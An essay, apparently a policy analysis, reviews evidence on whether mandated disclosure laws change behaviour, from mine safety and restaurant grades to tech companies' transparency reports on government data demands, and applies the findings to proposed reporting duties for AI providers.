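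The loss of productivity makes the result more believable. Working safely usually takes time, so a small drop in output per hour would be expected if mines changed how they worked, but odd if they had only become better at paperwork. However, the disaster may be a confounder. The share price of Massey Energy, the listed company that owned Upper Big Branch, collapsed after the explosion, and investors might have pressed other listed mining companies to improve even if Congress had done nothing.

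The disclosures probably work through those investors. Share prices and mutual fund holdings both responded when safety problems appeared in company filings, even though the same problems were already public. A fund manager who follows 200 companies reads their filings as part of the job and probably never visits the mine safety agency's website. Senior executives also have to sign the annual report, so they are likely to see the numbers at least once a year.

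A rule that moved OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of government demands from their websites into a securities filing would give the public no new facts, but the mining result suggests it could still have an effect.

### Tap water reports

Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 to make water suppliers tell their customers each year which contaminants they had found and which standards they had broken. The first reports came out in 1999. Suppliers that served at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every customer. Smaller ones could get permission to print it in a local newspaper, and the smallest only had to tell people it was available.

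Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that the larger suppliers that had to mail the reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These effects are much bigger than those in the power plant and mining studies, and they include only what mailing added, since the smaller suppliers also had to produce a report.

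It isn't clear why mailing should matter so much, since households can't switch to another water supplier and few people enjoy reading a table of contaminants in parts per billion. Local politics is a plausible explanation. Town governments run many of the suppliers in Massachusetts, so a resident who reads that the water broke a health standard knows whom to call. Managers may also have fixed problems early to avoid having to mail out the news, in which case the duty could work even if almost everyone threw the report away.

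But suppliers have some control over whether they are in violation. Under the federal bacteria rule of the time, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month broke the standard if more than 5% of them tested positive. With three positives in 40 samples, the rate is 7.5% and the supplier is in violation. If it takes another 20 samples and all are clean, the rate drops to 5% and the violation disappears, though the water is the same. *Sampling Out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) found evidence that Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples to avoid violations. The paper did not trace the practice to the mailed reports, and the practice can't explain a fall in every kind of violation. Still, the water may have improved by less than the violation counts suggest.

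An AI provider could lower its reported disclosure rate in the same way, by counting every misdirected email from a police officer as a refused demand.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In late 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county decided to make restaurants post their latest inspection result on a card near the door, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Restaurants began posting the cards in January 1998.

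*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. After the cards appeared in restaurant windows, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue began to depend more on how clean they were. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of the state. For years this was one of the most admired results in research on disclosure, because it seemed to show that the cards led to cleaner restaurants and fewer sick people.

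Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, retested the health result using more years of hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the 20% fall could not be attributed to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness there was unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year, an outbreak raises the number to 125, and it then returns to 100. That is a 20% fall, and if admissions in the rest of the state stay level, a policy introduced in between would seem to have caused all of it.

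They also ran a placebo test, checking for an effect in places where grading changes couldn't have caused one. Other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement as Los Angeles. This is very hard to reconcile with the original health finding.

The new analysis doesn't show that restaurants ignored the cards. Scores may really have gone up, but inspectors assign them, and an inspector may hesitate to give an 89 when that would deny the owner an A. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found that nearly every graded restaurant in San Diego received an A. Diners learn very little from such a card, though it may well reassure them.

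The Los Angeles case also illustrates a problem with timing. Legislators tend to pass disclosure laws after a scandal, when the problem is often at its worst. If a legislature made AI providers report government demands after a year with an unusually high number of them, the number would probably fall the next year with or without the law.

### Payments by oil and mining companies to governments

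Of the five laws, the European rules on payments by oil, gas and mining companies are the most similar to a duty on AI providers to disclose government demands, because they require companies to disclose their dealings with a state. The European Union adopted the rules in 2013, and its members brought them into force over the next few years. Large companies in these industries must publish what they pay each government, broken down by project and by type of payment, such as taxes, royalties, license fees and signing bonuses. They can leave out payments below €100,000. The aim was to help citizens of resource-rich countries ask where the money had gone.

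The rules contain no exemption for countries whose laws forbid publication. Companies had lobbied for one, but campaigners objected that it would let the most secretive governments opt out.

Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad*, compared companies under these rules with competitors that did not have to disclose. The companies that disclosed increased their payments to host governments, reduced their investment abroad and obtained fewer extraction licenses than their competitors. The effects were stronger for companies at higher risk of public shaming.

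The rise in payments could have several causes. A company that pays a poor country very little for its oil may be embarrassed once the figure is public and cut back on tax avoidance there. An official who can see what the same company pays in a neighboring country can ask for more. Some companies may also have stopped paying bribes, which don't appear in the reports, and paid larger official fees instead. Each of these would put more money in the public accounts, as the law's supporters hoped, but wouldn't guarantee that the government spends it well.

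The fall in investment is less clearly a good result. If disclosure makes a project more expensive for one company, a rival that need not disclose can outbid it for the license. This is a form of shifting in which business moves to another company, and it can happen without any firm intending it. Other explanations are possible, such as the growing pressure on European oil companies over climate change in these years, which may have made them more cautious than their American or Chinese rivals. The collapse in the oil price after 2014 is less of a problem for the study because it hit all of the companies at once.

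An AI provider would face a similar risk to its business, but the government's interests differ. An oil company can make itself look better by paying the host government more, which the government has no reason to oppose, while an AI provider has to give the government less of what it asked for. A government that resents this can take its contracts to a competitor that the duty doesn't cover, much as a host country can give its licenses to an oil company that doesn't publish its payments.

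### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that disclosure laws usually fail. For one to work, legislators have to pick the right information, companies have to present it properly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and make better decisions because of it. According to the paper, all of these steps often go wrong, and the last nearly always does. Many people dislike complicated decisions and try to avoid them. A form that covers everything is too long to read, and a short one is still one of hundreds that people receive. Simplifying the form doesn't fix this, because a simple account of a complicated matter usually leaves out something important. Legislators like these laws anyway, since they cost the public budget little and few people oppose them, and a legislature that has passed one may feel that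 it has dealt with the problem.

*The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung, Graham and Fagotto, 2006) compared eight American disclosure systems and concluded that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the everyday routines of both the people who use it and the companies that provide it. Users have to come across the information when they are already making a decision, in a form they can act on. Companies then have to notice that users are acting on it and change how they run the business.

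Ben-Shahar and Schneider were thinking mainly of ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation. Three of the five laws barely involve such people. Investors, rival managers, campaigners and officials read the disclosures about carbon emissions, mine safety and oil payments, many of them as part of their jobs. Their response seems to have been enough to change what companies did, so the failings of ordinary readers didn't matter much. The mining result fits Weil and colleagues' argument especially well, because the only thing that changed was whether the information reached investors in the course of their normal work.

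The power plant example gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about legislators. Yang and colleagues note that the greenhouse-gas program's main purpose was to inform a future emissions standard, carbon tax or cap-and-trade system. Congress has since enacted neither a carbon tax nor a national cap on carbon dioxide. Disclosure probably wasn't the reason, though, since a cap-and-trade bill was already failing in the Senate in 2010 for lack of votes.

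The tap water result fits neither theory well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect people to ignore technical documents like the mailed report, yet violations fell by a third or more. Weil and colleagues would also have trouble predicting this, because customers had no regular decision in which to use the report. Their theory could explain the result if a few angry phone calls counted as a routine, but that is a very loose reading of it.

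Restaurant grades should have been an easy success under Weil and colleagues' theory, because diners see a single letter at the door while deciding where to eat and owners see the effect in the day's takings. Weil and colleagues did count the grades as a success, on the evidence available in 2006. The reported fall in illness has not held up, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's pessimism now looks closer to the truth, though not for the reasons they stress. Diners could understand the grades, but a better grade did not reliably mean safer food. Neither theory pays enough attention to the possibility that everyone uses the information and it measures the wrong thing.

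In the oil case, both sides seem to have made the figures part of their routine decisions, and the companies paid more, as Weil and colleagues would expect. The companies also lost licenses to rivals. Companies will try to avoid publishing information that affects people's decisions, so a disclosure law that has an effect is more likely to produce shifting than one that everyone ignores.

Few people have a routine that would lead them to consult an AI provider's report on government demands. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask a question isn't choosing a provider at that moment. The purchasing departments of large companies are probably the best candidates to use these reports, since they review their suppliers every year and could add a question about how each one handles demands for data.

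## Transparency reports by internet and telephone companies since 2010

Internet companies have published counts of government demands since 2010, mostly without a law requiring it. These reports are the closest precedent for what a reporting duty might make AI providers publish, but they don't test the effect of such a duty well because the companies chose to report. A company that wants to look protective of its users is more likely both to publish figures and to resist demands, so comparing it with a company that publishes nothing would probably exaggerate the reports' effect.

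### How the reports spread

Google published the first transparency report in 2010, covering demands for user data and for the removal of content. New America's *Case Study #3* attributes the decision partly to Google's troubles in China and partly to its wish to reform the US law on when police can get data from online services. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter followed over the next three years.

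Campaigners encouraged companies to publish transparency reports. In 2011 the EFF started a scorecard called "Who Has Your Back?", which gave companies stars for practices such as requiring a warrant, publishing a transparency report and telling users about demands. In November 2013 the chart covered 18 companies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google transparency report curiously opaque, thanks to FBI gag order*. Twitter and the internet provider Sonic.net had all six stars and Verizon had none. Google was one star short because it did not yet alert users to government requests for their data.

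The scorecard mattered less than Edward Snowden, who began disclosing the National Security Agency's surveillance in mid-2013. American companies then had to reassure customers, many of them abroad, that they weren't simply handing everything over to the government. Within a year, almost all the major online services published transparency reports, and phone and cable companies did so for the first time. New America counts more than fifty US companies that eventually published such reports. Worldwide, the number rose from two in 2012 to 71 in 2020, according to figures from the campaign group Access Now cited in *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022).

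### What the companies count

A typical report gives the number of demands in a six-month period, the number of accounts they named and the share that led the company to disclose some data. Many companies break these figures down by country or by type of legal process. They list US national-security demands separately, in the broad ranges that the law allows.

Counting rules can greatly affect the reported figures. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that the company counts an account twice if police first send a subpoena for it and later a warrant. Google also counts accounts that turn out not to exist, but it may leave accounts out when a demand identifies people by something other than their accounts. An order for data on everyone who fits a description could therefore add one to the number of demands and nothing to the number of accounts. Other companies count differently,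 and New America concedes that this makes their figures hard to compare or combine.

Transparency reports mostly omit informal government pressure. An official who wants a post removed can flag it as a breach of the platform's own rules, and if the company agrees, it usually records the removal as an ordinary moderation decision. Ross (2026), in *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, describes a Global Network Initiative meeting at which companies said that capturing these cases could mean reworking their data systems. *Privacy and Transparency Online* (2015), by Freedom Online Coalition Working Group 3, drew on interviews with eight companies and seven governments and had already found little transparency about cooperation that the law did not clearly define. Company officials also feared that publishing more would anger governments, with consequences ranging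 from "temporary discomfort to real risks to employees".

Ross adds that current reports don't seem to cover attempts by governments to change an AI system's training data or guardrails.

### Did companies or governments change?

In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, Parsons (2017) examined telecommunications companies' reports, with particular attention to Canada. He judged them by Weil, Fung and Graham's theory, under which transparency works only if readers act on the information and companies respond.

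Parsons found voluntary transparency reports somewhat effective at changing companies and largely ineffective at making governments more accountable. The abstract, which appears in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017), gives only one example of a change in companies, which is that they may put more information in their reports. A company could do this and still answer every government demand exactly as before. The reports did not necessarily lead governments to reveal more about their own surveillance.

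Parsons's larger worry was that counting requests hides how companies make access easy. The Canadian reports routinely omitted help with surveillance that no law required. For example, a phone company could show police which records to ask for, build a website that returns them within minutes, and truthfully report 10,000 requests a year without revealing either practice. Parsons (2015), in *Do Transparency Reports Matter for Public Policy?*, had proposed that companies also publish their handbooks for police, so that people could see how much data each type of request produces and on what terms.

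The problem is worst when a government has direct access, meaning it taps a company's data streams without asking each time. The company then has no requests to count, so it could report zero whether the government sees none of its data or all of it.

New America judges transparency reports much more favorably, mainly because it uses a different measure of success. It looks at how the practice spread, as each company that published a report put pressure on its competitors, and at how many companies added detail over time. It also notes that internet companies and privacy groups campaigned together for the right to publish basic figures on national-security demands, and that Congress granted part of what they wanted in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. This concession counts against the more pessimistic half of Parsons's findings. But it came two years after Snowden's disclosures, and Congress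 might have acted even if no company had published a transparency report.

Neither account shows that companies handed over less data. Ballard and Parsons later scored the reports of 13 phone and internet providers in Canada, Britain and the US, but said they had not tested whether better reports led to more accountability. They found that an official standard can make reporting worse. After the Canadian government issued voluntary guidelines, two companies cited them to justify reporting demands in ranges of 0–100, but didn't follow the rest of the guidelines. Readers can't tell from a range of 0–100 whether the company received any demands.

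The best evidence of changed conduct is Ross's anecdote about an unnamed company that made significant changes to how it collects and keeps user data, partly because government demands were getting broader. Ross argues that the figures a company gathers for its transparency report can help make the case for such changes inside the company. Google made a similar change when it decided to store location data in a way that defeated geofence warrants. If the reports work this way, most of their effect comes from companies counting the demands they receive, and that effect would not appear as refusals to comply.

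### Google's disclosure rate

Google's *Global requests for user information* gives the company's disclosure rate for every half-year from late 2010 to early 2024. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Demands | Some data disclosed | No data disclosed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2010 | 14,201 | 76% | 3,400 |
| Jan–Jun 2013 | 25,879 | 65% | 9,100 |
| Jul–Dec 2016 | 45,550 | 60% | 18,200 |
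| Jan–Jun 2020 | 103,816 | 76% | 24,900 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 236,520 | 82% | 42,600 |

On a simple reading, Google resisted government demands more and more until 2016 and has resisted less and less since then. The timing doesn't fit the idea that public attention drives resistance, because most of the fall in Google's compliance rate came before the Snowden disclosures, and the rate then stayed between 63% and 65% until early 2016, while interest in surveillance was at its height.

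But the rate can't show resistance by itself. If R is the share of demands that a company refuses in full and E is the share for which it searches and finds nothing, then

disclosure rate = 1 − R − E

Google publishes the rate without separating R from E. It also counts a demand as disclosed if it hands over any data, so the rate doesn't change when a Google lawyer narrows an order from a thousand accounts to one, even though this protects the users of the other 999.

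Microsoft does separate the two. Its figures for early 2013 come from its *Law Enforcement Requests Report 2013* (2013), those for late 2015 from eWeek's *Microsoft*, and those for late 2025, which cover only consumer accounts, from Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*.

| Period | Rejected | No data found | Some data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2013 | 2.4% | 18.2% | 79% |
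| Jul–Dec 2015 | 13% | 18.5% | 68% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 20.6% | 13.0% | 66% |

Microsoft disclosed no data in response to about a fifth of the government demands it received in early 2013. It had rejected only one in nine of those demands and found no data for the rest, so the share without data overstates how often it resisted. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of demands that Microsoft rejected rose by more than half, but the disclosure rate hardly changed because searches that found no data became less common.

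Even the rejections are hard to interpret. Microsoft says it may reject a demand because it is unsigned, has the wrong dates or should have gone to another company, so a rejection doesn't necessarily show that Microsoft was protecting privacy. And while the company's disclosure rate fell by 13 points, the number of demands that led it to hand over the most sensitive material, content such as the text of emails, rose from 817 in early 2013 to about 1,400 in late 2025.

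Agencies also adapt their demands to companies' responses. If a company rejects 20 of every 100 demands for faulty paperwork, officials will probably learn to fill in the forms correctly, and the disclosure rate will rise even though the company's rule hasn't changed. A company with a reputation for strictness may receive only well-founded demands and grant nearly all of them. Its rate could then match that of a company that never checks. The rise in Google's disclosure rate since 2016 could reflect better-prepared demands, fewer searches that found no data, or laxer review, and its published figures don't show which.

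### Reddit, Google and critics of immigration enforcement

Google and Reddit gave very different answers to some similar demands from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a US agency within the Department of Homeland Security, even though both companies have reported disclosure rates of 82%. Google's rate covers demands worldwide in early 2024, while Reddit's covers US demands in early 2025, according to The Intercept's *A Redditor Criticized ICE* (2026).

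ICE made these demands with administrative subpoenas, which the agency issues itself. A company that objects can decline to comply and leave the agency to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Under the earlier model, disclosure has a good chance of changing a company's decision here because refusing is fairly easy.

In spring 2025 ICE subpoenaed Google for data about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a British student journalist who had briefly attended a pro-Palestinian protest in the US. Google handed over the data on 8 May without warning Thomas-Johnson, who therefore had no chance to contest the subpoena, The Intercept (2025) reported. Thomas-Johnson had already left the country. In early 2026 the EFF, which represents Thomas-Johnson, and the ACLU of Northern California asked Google, Reddit and five other companies to resist such subpoenas unless a court intervened, according to The Intercept (2026).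 The EFF alleges that Google has a "hidden and systematic practice" of breaking its promise to notify users first.

In the second half of 2025, Reddit received three Homeland Security subpoenas concerning 11 users who had criticized ICE. Reddit objected that the posts were protected speech, and the government withdrew all three subpoenas. Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026) reports this, citing Reddit's transparency report.

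In March 2026 ICE cited a 1930 tariff law to demand that Reddit identify another user, and asked Reddit to keep the demand secret. In one of the harshest posts, the user had hoped that an ICE officer who shot a woman in Minneapolis would move to a state prison. Reddit told the user about the demand two days after receiving it. The user's lawyers went to court, and the government withdrew the demand on 27 March. On 31 March Reddit received a grand jury subpoena for the same user's data, covering a period about three times as long as the first demand had.

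A grand jury meets in secret to decide whether to bring criminal charges. Its subpoenas, which prosecutors usually issue themselves, are much harder to resist. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*, a former federal prosecutor recalls only one attempt to quash a grand jury subpoena in 37 years, and it failed.

Reddit nevertheless contested four of these demands in the first half of 2026, all concerning content about ICE. The prosecutors withdrew the demands or stopped pursuing them, and Reddit published this in November, according to Whittaker's *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (2026). Whittaker treats the subpoena of 31 March as one of the four. But a federal judge refused to quash that subpoena in June, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026).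 Either the prosecutors dropped the subpoena after winning in court, or it was not one of the four.

Google and Reddit both publish transparency reports, so publishing alone can't explain the difference between them. Whether a company notifies the user probably explains more. Users and their pro bono lawyers won most of the known court victories, largely without the companies. In September 2025, for example, Meta told ICE that the agency lacked the legal authority for two subpoenas about accounts that tracked immigration agents in Pennsylvania. Meta then told the users that it would comply anyway unless they went to court within ten days, a chance Thomas-Johnson never got. The users went to court with the ACLU's help, and ICE withdrew the subpoenas.

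The number of demands a company receives may also affect how it responds. Google received about 1,300 a day in early 2024, while Reddit received six or seven a day in early 2025, so a lawyer at Reddit has a better chance of noticing that a tariff law is an odd basis for unmasking a critic. Reddit also has more to lose from identifying users, since many people use it because they can post anonymously.

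The kind of report a company publishes may also affect how it responds to demands. The EFF found that only Reddit seems to give separate figures for Homeland Security subpoenas. Google counts the demand for Thomas-Johnson's data within a very large total. Reddit's legal team may fight harder if it expects to describe these cases in public, but it's just as plausible that Reddit describes them because it fought and is proud of having done so.

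Google does not always comply either. In April 2026 it objected within four days to a demand for data on ten YouTube accounts used to report on a protest at a Minnesota church, including those of the journalists Georgia Fort and Don Lemon. A grand jury subpoena for Fort's and Lemon's account data followed, but the government dropped it in May, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Reporters’ YouTube accounts subpoenaed; orders later dropped*. T-Mobile received a demand about Fort and others on 12 April and handed over the data the same day. T-Mobile has published transparency reports too, but Ballard and Parsons had given it a poor score on notifying customers and helping them find out about demands.

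Most of these cases come from the EFF's list. A subpoena usually becomes public because a company warned the user or described the demand in a report. If a company complied and told nobody, the case is unlikely to be on the list, so resistance is probably rarer than these examples suggest.

ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) says that government officials began shifting to grand jury subpoenas after users and companies pushed back on administrative ones. The class action it announces, which four users filed on 16 November, cites 35 grand jury subpoenas from a single investigation. The change resembles the power plant study, in which companies shifted pollution to plants that didn't have to report, except that here the government is shifting to a legal instrument that is secret and harder to refuse. If the change works,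 companies' disclosure rates will rise even though they are no less willing to resist.

Companies can partly protect themselves from retaliation by resisting as a group. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a brief that trade groups filed jointly with the EFF and the ACLU in October to support a challenge to one of these subpoenas. An official who resents the brief will find it harder to punish any one company for it.

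Reddit's report came out months after the period it covers, so the published figures can't have made the prosecutors back down. The figures could still affect later cases, because other companies now know that prosecutors sometimes back down when a company objects.

### Who still reads the reports

At the Global Network Initiative's 2026 meeting, people from several sectors had the impression that outsiders read transparency reports less often and less closely than they used to. Some companies said campaigners rarely contact them after a report comes out.

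The campaigners replied that they still depend on the reports. Bolo Bhi, a digital rights group in Pakistan, regularly uses them in lawsuits against officials who misuse their powers over companies. Paradigm Initiative uses them to assess government requests for data in its yearly survey of digital rights across Africa. Both sides may be right, since a lawyer who cites a company's figures in court has no particular reason to tell the company. Nobody at the meeting seems to have had readership figures, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

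Managers who think nobody reads the report have little reason to improve it, or to fight a demand because of how it would look in the report, even if they are wrong about their readers. Ross suggests that campaigners could start by telling companies when they have used a report.

Laws that require other kinds of transparency are adding to the problem. The European Union, India, Japan and Britain all require online platforms to publish reports, though these laws less often cover government demands. The reports give campaigners more to read while their budgets are shrinking. Ross writes that the new duties seem to be weakening support for voluntary reports on government demands in some companies, but have strengthened the habit of publishing in others. A law that required only a total count might therefore lead some companies to drop details they now volunteer, including the kind that made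 Reddit's four cases public.

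## National-security demands that companies may report only in ranges

The US national-security demands that companies may report only in broad ranges are mainly national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

### Letters, orders and gags

The FBI can issue national security letters without a judge's approval. It can use them to demand account details and records of who contacted whom, but not the content of messages. The records must be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. FISA orders can also cover content. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly meets in secret, must approve most orders for surveillance inside the United States. Under Section 702 of FISA, officials can send companies directives to surveil foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target.

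Both kinds of demand usually come with a gag order. For a national security letter, a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy. The company can challenge the gag in court, but it can't warn the user until it wins, so the user can't contest the demand as ICE's critics did.

Until 2014 the government classified even the total number of these demands that a company received. It relaxed this after the Snowden disclosures, and Congress put a version of the new policy into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a company under a gag may choose one of four formats:

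| Width of reporting band | What the company counts | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders separately | Every six months | None for letters, 180 days for FISA |
| 500 | The same three categories | Every six months | None for letters, 180 days for FISA |
| 250 | One combined total | Every six months | None |
| 100 | One combined total | Once a year | One year |

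Each format has matching bands for the number of accounts targeted. In the two widest formats, the company must also wait 540 days before including the first FISA order for a new product. If officials served the company with such an order in a new chatbot's first week, the company could not include it until the chatbot was about 18 months old.

None of this requires a company to publish anything. The formats also cover only demands that the company "was required to comply" with, so they exclude refusals and can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate.

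### What 0–99 can hide

Anthropic uses the narrowest band. After the required one-year delay, it reported 0–99 national-security demands targeting 0–99 accounts for 2024, the same ranges as for 2023.

If the company received 40 demands in 2023 and 80 in 2024, it would publish the same range for both years. It would also do so if it received none in 2023 and 99 in 2024. But a rise from 99 to 100 would move it into the next range and look like a jump. Customers and reporters can't react to changes hidden within a range, and they would learn of any visible change at least a year late.

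The ranges do set an upper limit. These demands targeted fewer than 100 Claude accounts in 2024, a tiny share of the total. But while a company in the lowest band can use its figures to reassure customers, its critics can't use them to show that any surveillance took place, because the band starts at zero.

The limits apply only to companies under a gag, so a company that has never received a demand can apparently say so. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, lists "None" for every half-year from mid-2019 to mid-2025. Anthropic's use of a range is therefore a hint that it has received at least one demand at some point, though a cautious legal department might use the range anyway.

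The ranges hide much less about companies that receive thousands of demands. iTnews' *Apple sees steep increase in US national security requests* says Apple once reported up to 16,249 in half a year. If Apple was using bands of 250, the true figure was at least 16,000, and any rise of more than about 1.6% would have moved it into a higher band. The ranges therefore hide the most about companies that receive few demands, which include Anthropic and probably other AI providers.

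### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft transparency report covering the second half of 2013 and asked which parts it could lawfully publish. The draft gave exact numbers, including any zeros, as well as bands of 100 and 25 that started at 1. Even the bands would have shown readers whether Twitter had received any demands. The FBI replied that the figures were classified and suggested that Twitter could tell users that surveillance affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of them.

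Twitter sued that October. The trial judge at first found the government's evidence insufficient and told it to start security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. One passed the background check, but the government still refused access to the secret evidence, saying the lawyer had no need to know it. The government then gave the judge a more detailed secret statement, and the judge ruled in its favor.

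Twitter lost its appeal in March 2023. Bress and VanDyke (2023), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a speech restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the government had done so. An FBI official had explained that exact numbers would reveal whether surveillance of Twitter was rising or falling, whether the FBI was collecting content there, and whether Twitter had ever received a particular kind of order. If Twitter published its numbers, other companies would follow, and terrorists could compare services and choose the one the FBI watched least.

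Twitter argued that the FBI could consider only the harm from Twitter's own report, not from what other companies might publish later. The court held that the FBI had examined Twitter's case individually and could also consider the wider consequences. Twitter also wanted the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required for film censorship, which require the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. The court held that those rules did not extend to information that a company learns only through a confidential government demand. It also held that unclassified summaries of the evidence were enough for Twitter's lawyers.

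The Supreme Court declined to review the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023). The EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security".

The FBI's worry has some merit, especially for a small service, where a handful of orders might point to a particular investigation. But a terrorist can already learn something similar from Automattic's report of "None", and Twitter's figures were more than nine years old when the appeals court ruled. The FBI most wanted to hide whether demands are rising and whether they reach what people write, which the public would need to know to judge a provider. Congress could change the ranges, but the federal gag would almost certainly override a state law that ordered AI providers to publish exact numbers.

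### Two counts of the same thing

Governments can also count their own demands, which lets outsiders compare those figures with the companies'. For 2014, the four largest US mobile carriers reported roughly three times as many wiretaps as the federal courts' official count. Double counting may explain much of the gap. If a judge signs one order for a suspect who has phones with three carriers, the courts count one wiretap and the carriers together count three. But some judges and prosecutors may also have failed to file their reports, and with only the official count, people would have had little reason to suspect this.

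Even two government offices can count the same orders differently. In March 2025 the surveillance court issued one order renewing three certifications, the documents that set out the subjects on which the government may collect intelligence under Section 702. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counts this as one order, while the courts' administrative office counts each certification separately.

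Reporting bands make useful comparisons of national-security demands almost impossible. ODNI publishes a national count of national security letters, but if 50 companies each report 0–99 demands of all kinds, their combined total could be anywhere from 0 to 4,950.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

Under Section 702, the government may target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. FBI agents can search this material for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The government began publishing the number of these searches for 2021 and changed its counting method for 2022. The later figures come from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet.

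| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Transparency may have contributed to the fall, but several other things changed too. In 2021 the FBI altered its systems so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default. This probably kept the 2022 figure well below what it would have been. The change came too early to explain most of the 90% fall in 2024, unless agents took years to adjust.

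The surveillance court had also criticized the FBI for improper searches, and the FBI had reason to take this seriously because the court reviews the search rules whenever the government renews the program. Section 702 was also due to expire at the end of 2023, and a high search count would have helped the members of Congress who wanted to restrict it. Congress extended it to April 2024 and then renewed it for two years.

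The renewal law largely banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also wrote the FBI's existing controls into statute and added penalties for breaking the rules. ODNI attributes the low numbers since then mainly to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff applying the new law. An agency's explanation of its own good results deserves some skepticism, but the timing is consistent with it.

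The timing makes a reporting duty a less likely explanation. Until the 2024 law, Congress had exempted the FBI from counting these searches, so the earlier figures were voluntary. A new duty to give congressional committees quarterly figures took effect in January 2025, and searches rose by a third that year.

The same annual reports also give the number of foreigners targeted under Section 702, which offers a rough comparison. That number rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, and according to ODNI it has risen every year since publication began, except in 2020. If publishing a number were enough to push it down, this one should have fallen too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because foreigners abroad can't vote for Congress and the 2024 law did not put similar limits on targeting them.

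Most of the 2024 fall therefore probably came from the new rules and their penalties. Publication may still have helped to get those rules passed, since Congress had to vote on renewal and critics could quote the published number. States similarly used figures from the Toxics Release Inventory to set targets.

The fall may also be smaller than it looks. Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, reports that a surveillance court judge objected to tools that analysts used to process messages, reportedly because a filter let them find Americans' information in a way that should have counted as a search. If FBI agents used the filter, some searches may have continued without appearing in the published figures. Two senators and several civil liberties organizations say the government had to declassify the judge's opinion by 13 September 2026. It was still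 secret in late October, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to get it. Section 702 lapsed in summer 2026, though a court ruling lets collection continue until March 2027.

### The secret British order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, according to the EFF (2025). Such a notice requires a company to keep or build the means to carry out surveillance, and the company may not reveal the notice. Apple offered an optional iCloud setting, Advanced Data Protection, which keeps encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple can't read their data. Reporters learned of the notice in February, and Apple then withdrew the setting in Britain.

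Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal disagreed and named the parties in April 2025 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order the previous month covering only British users. Apple's first case ended that month because circumstances had changed, and it brought another in July 2026.

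On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It found that adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't already find elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The notice's details remain secret, and the tribunal hasn't decided whether it is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

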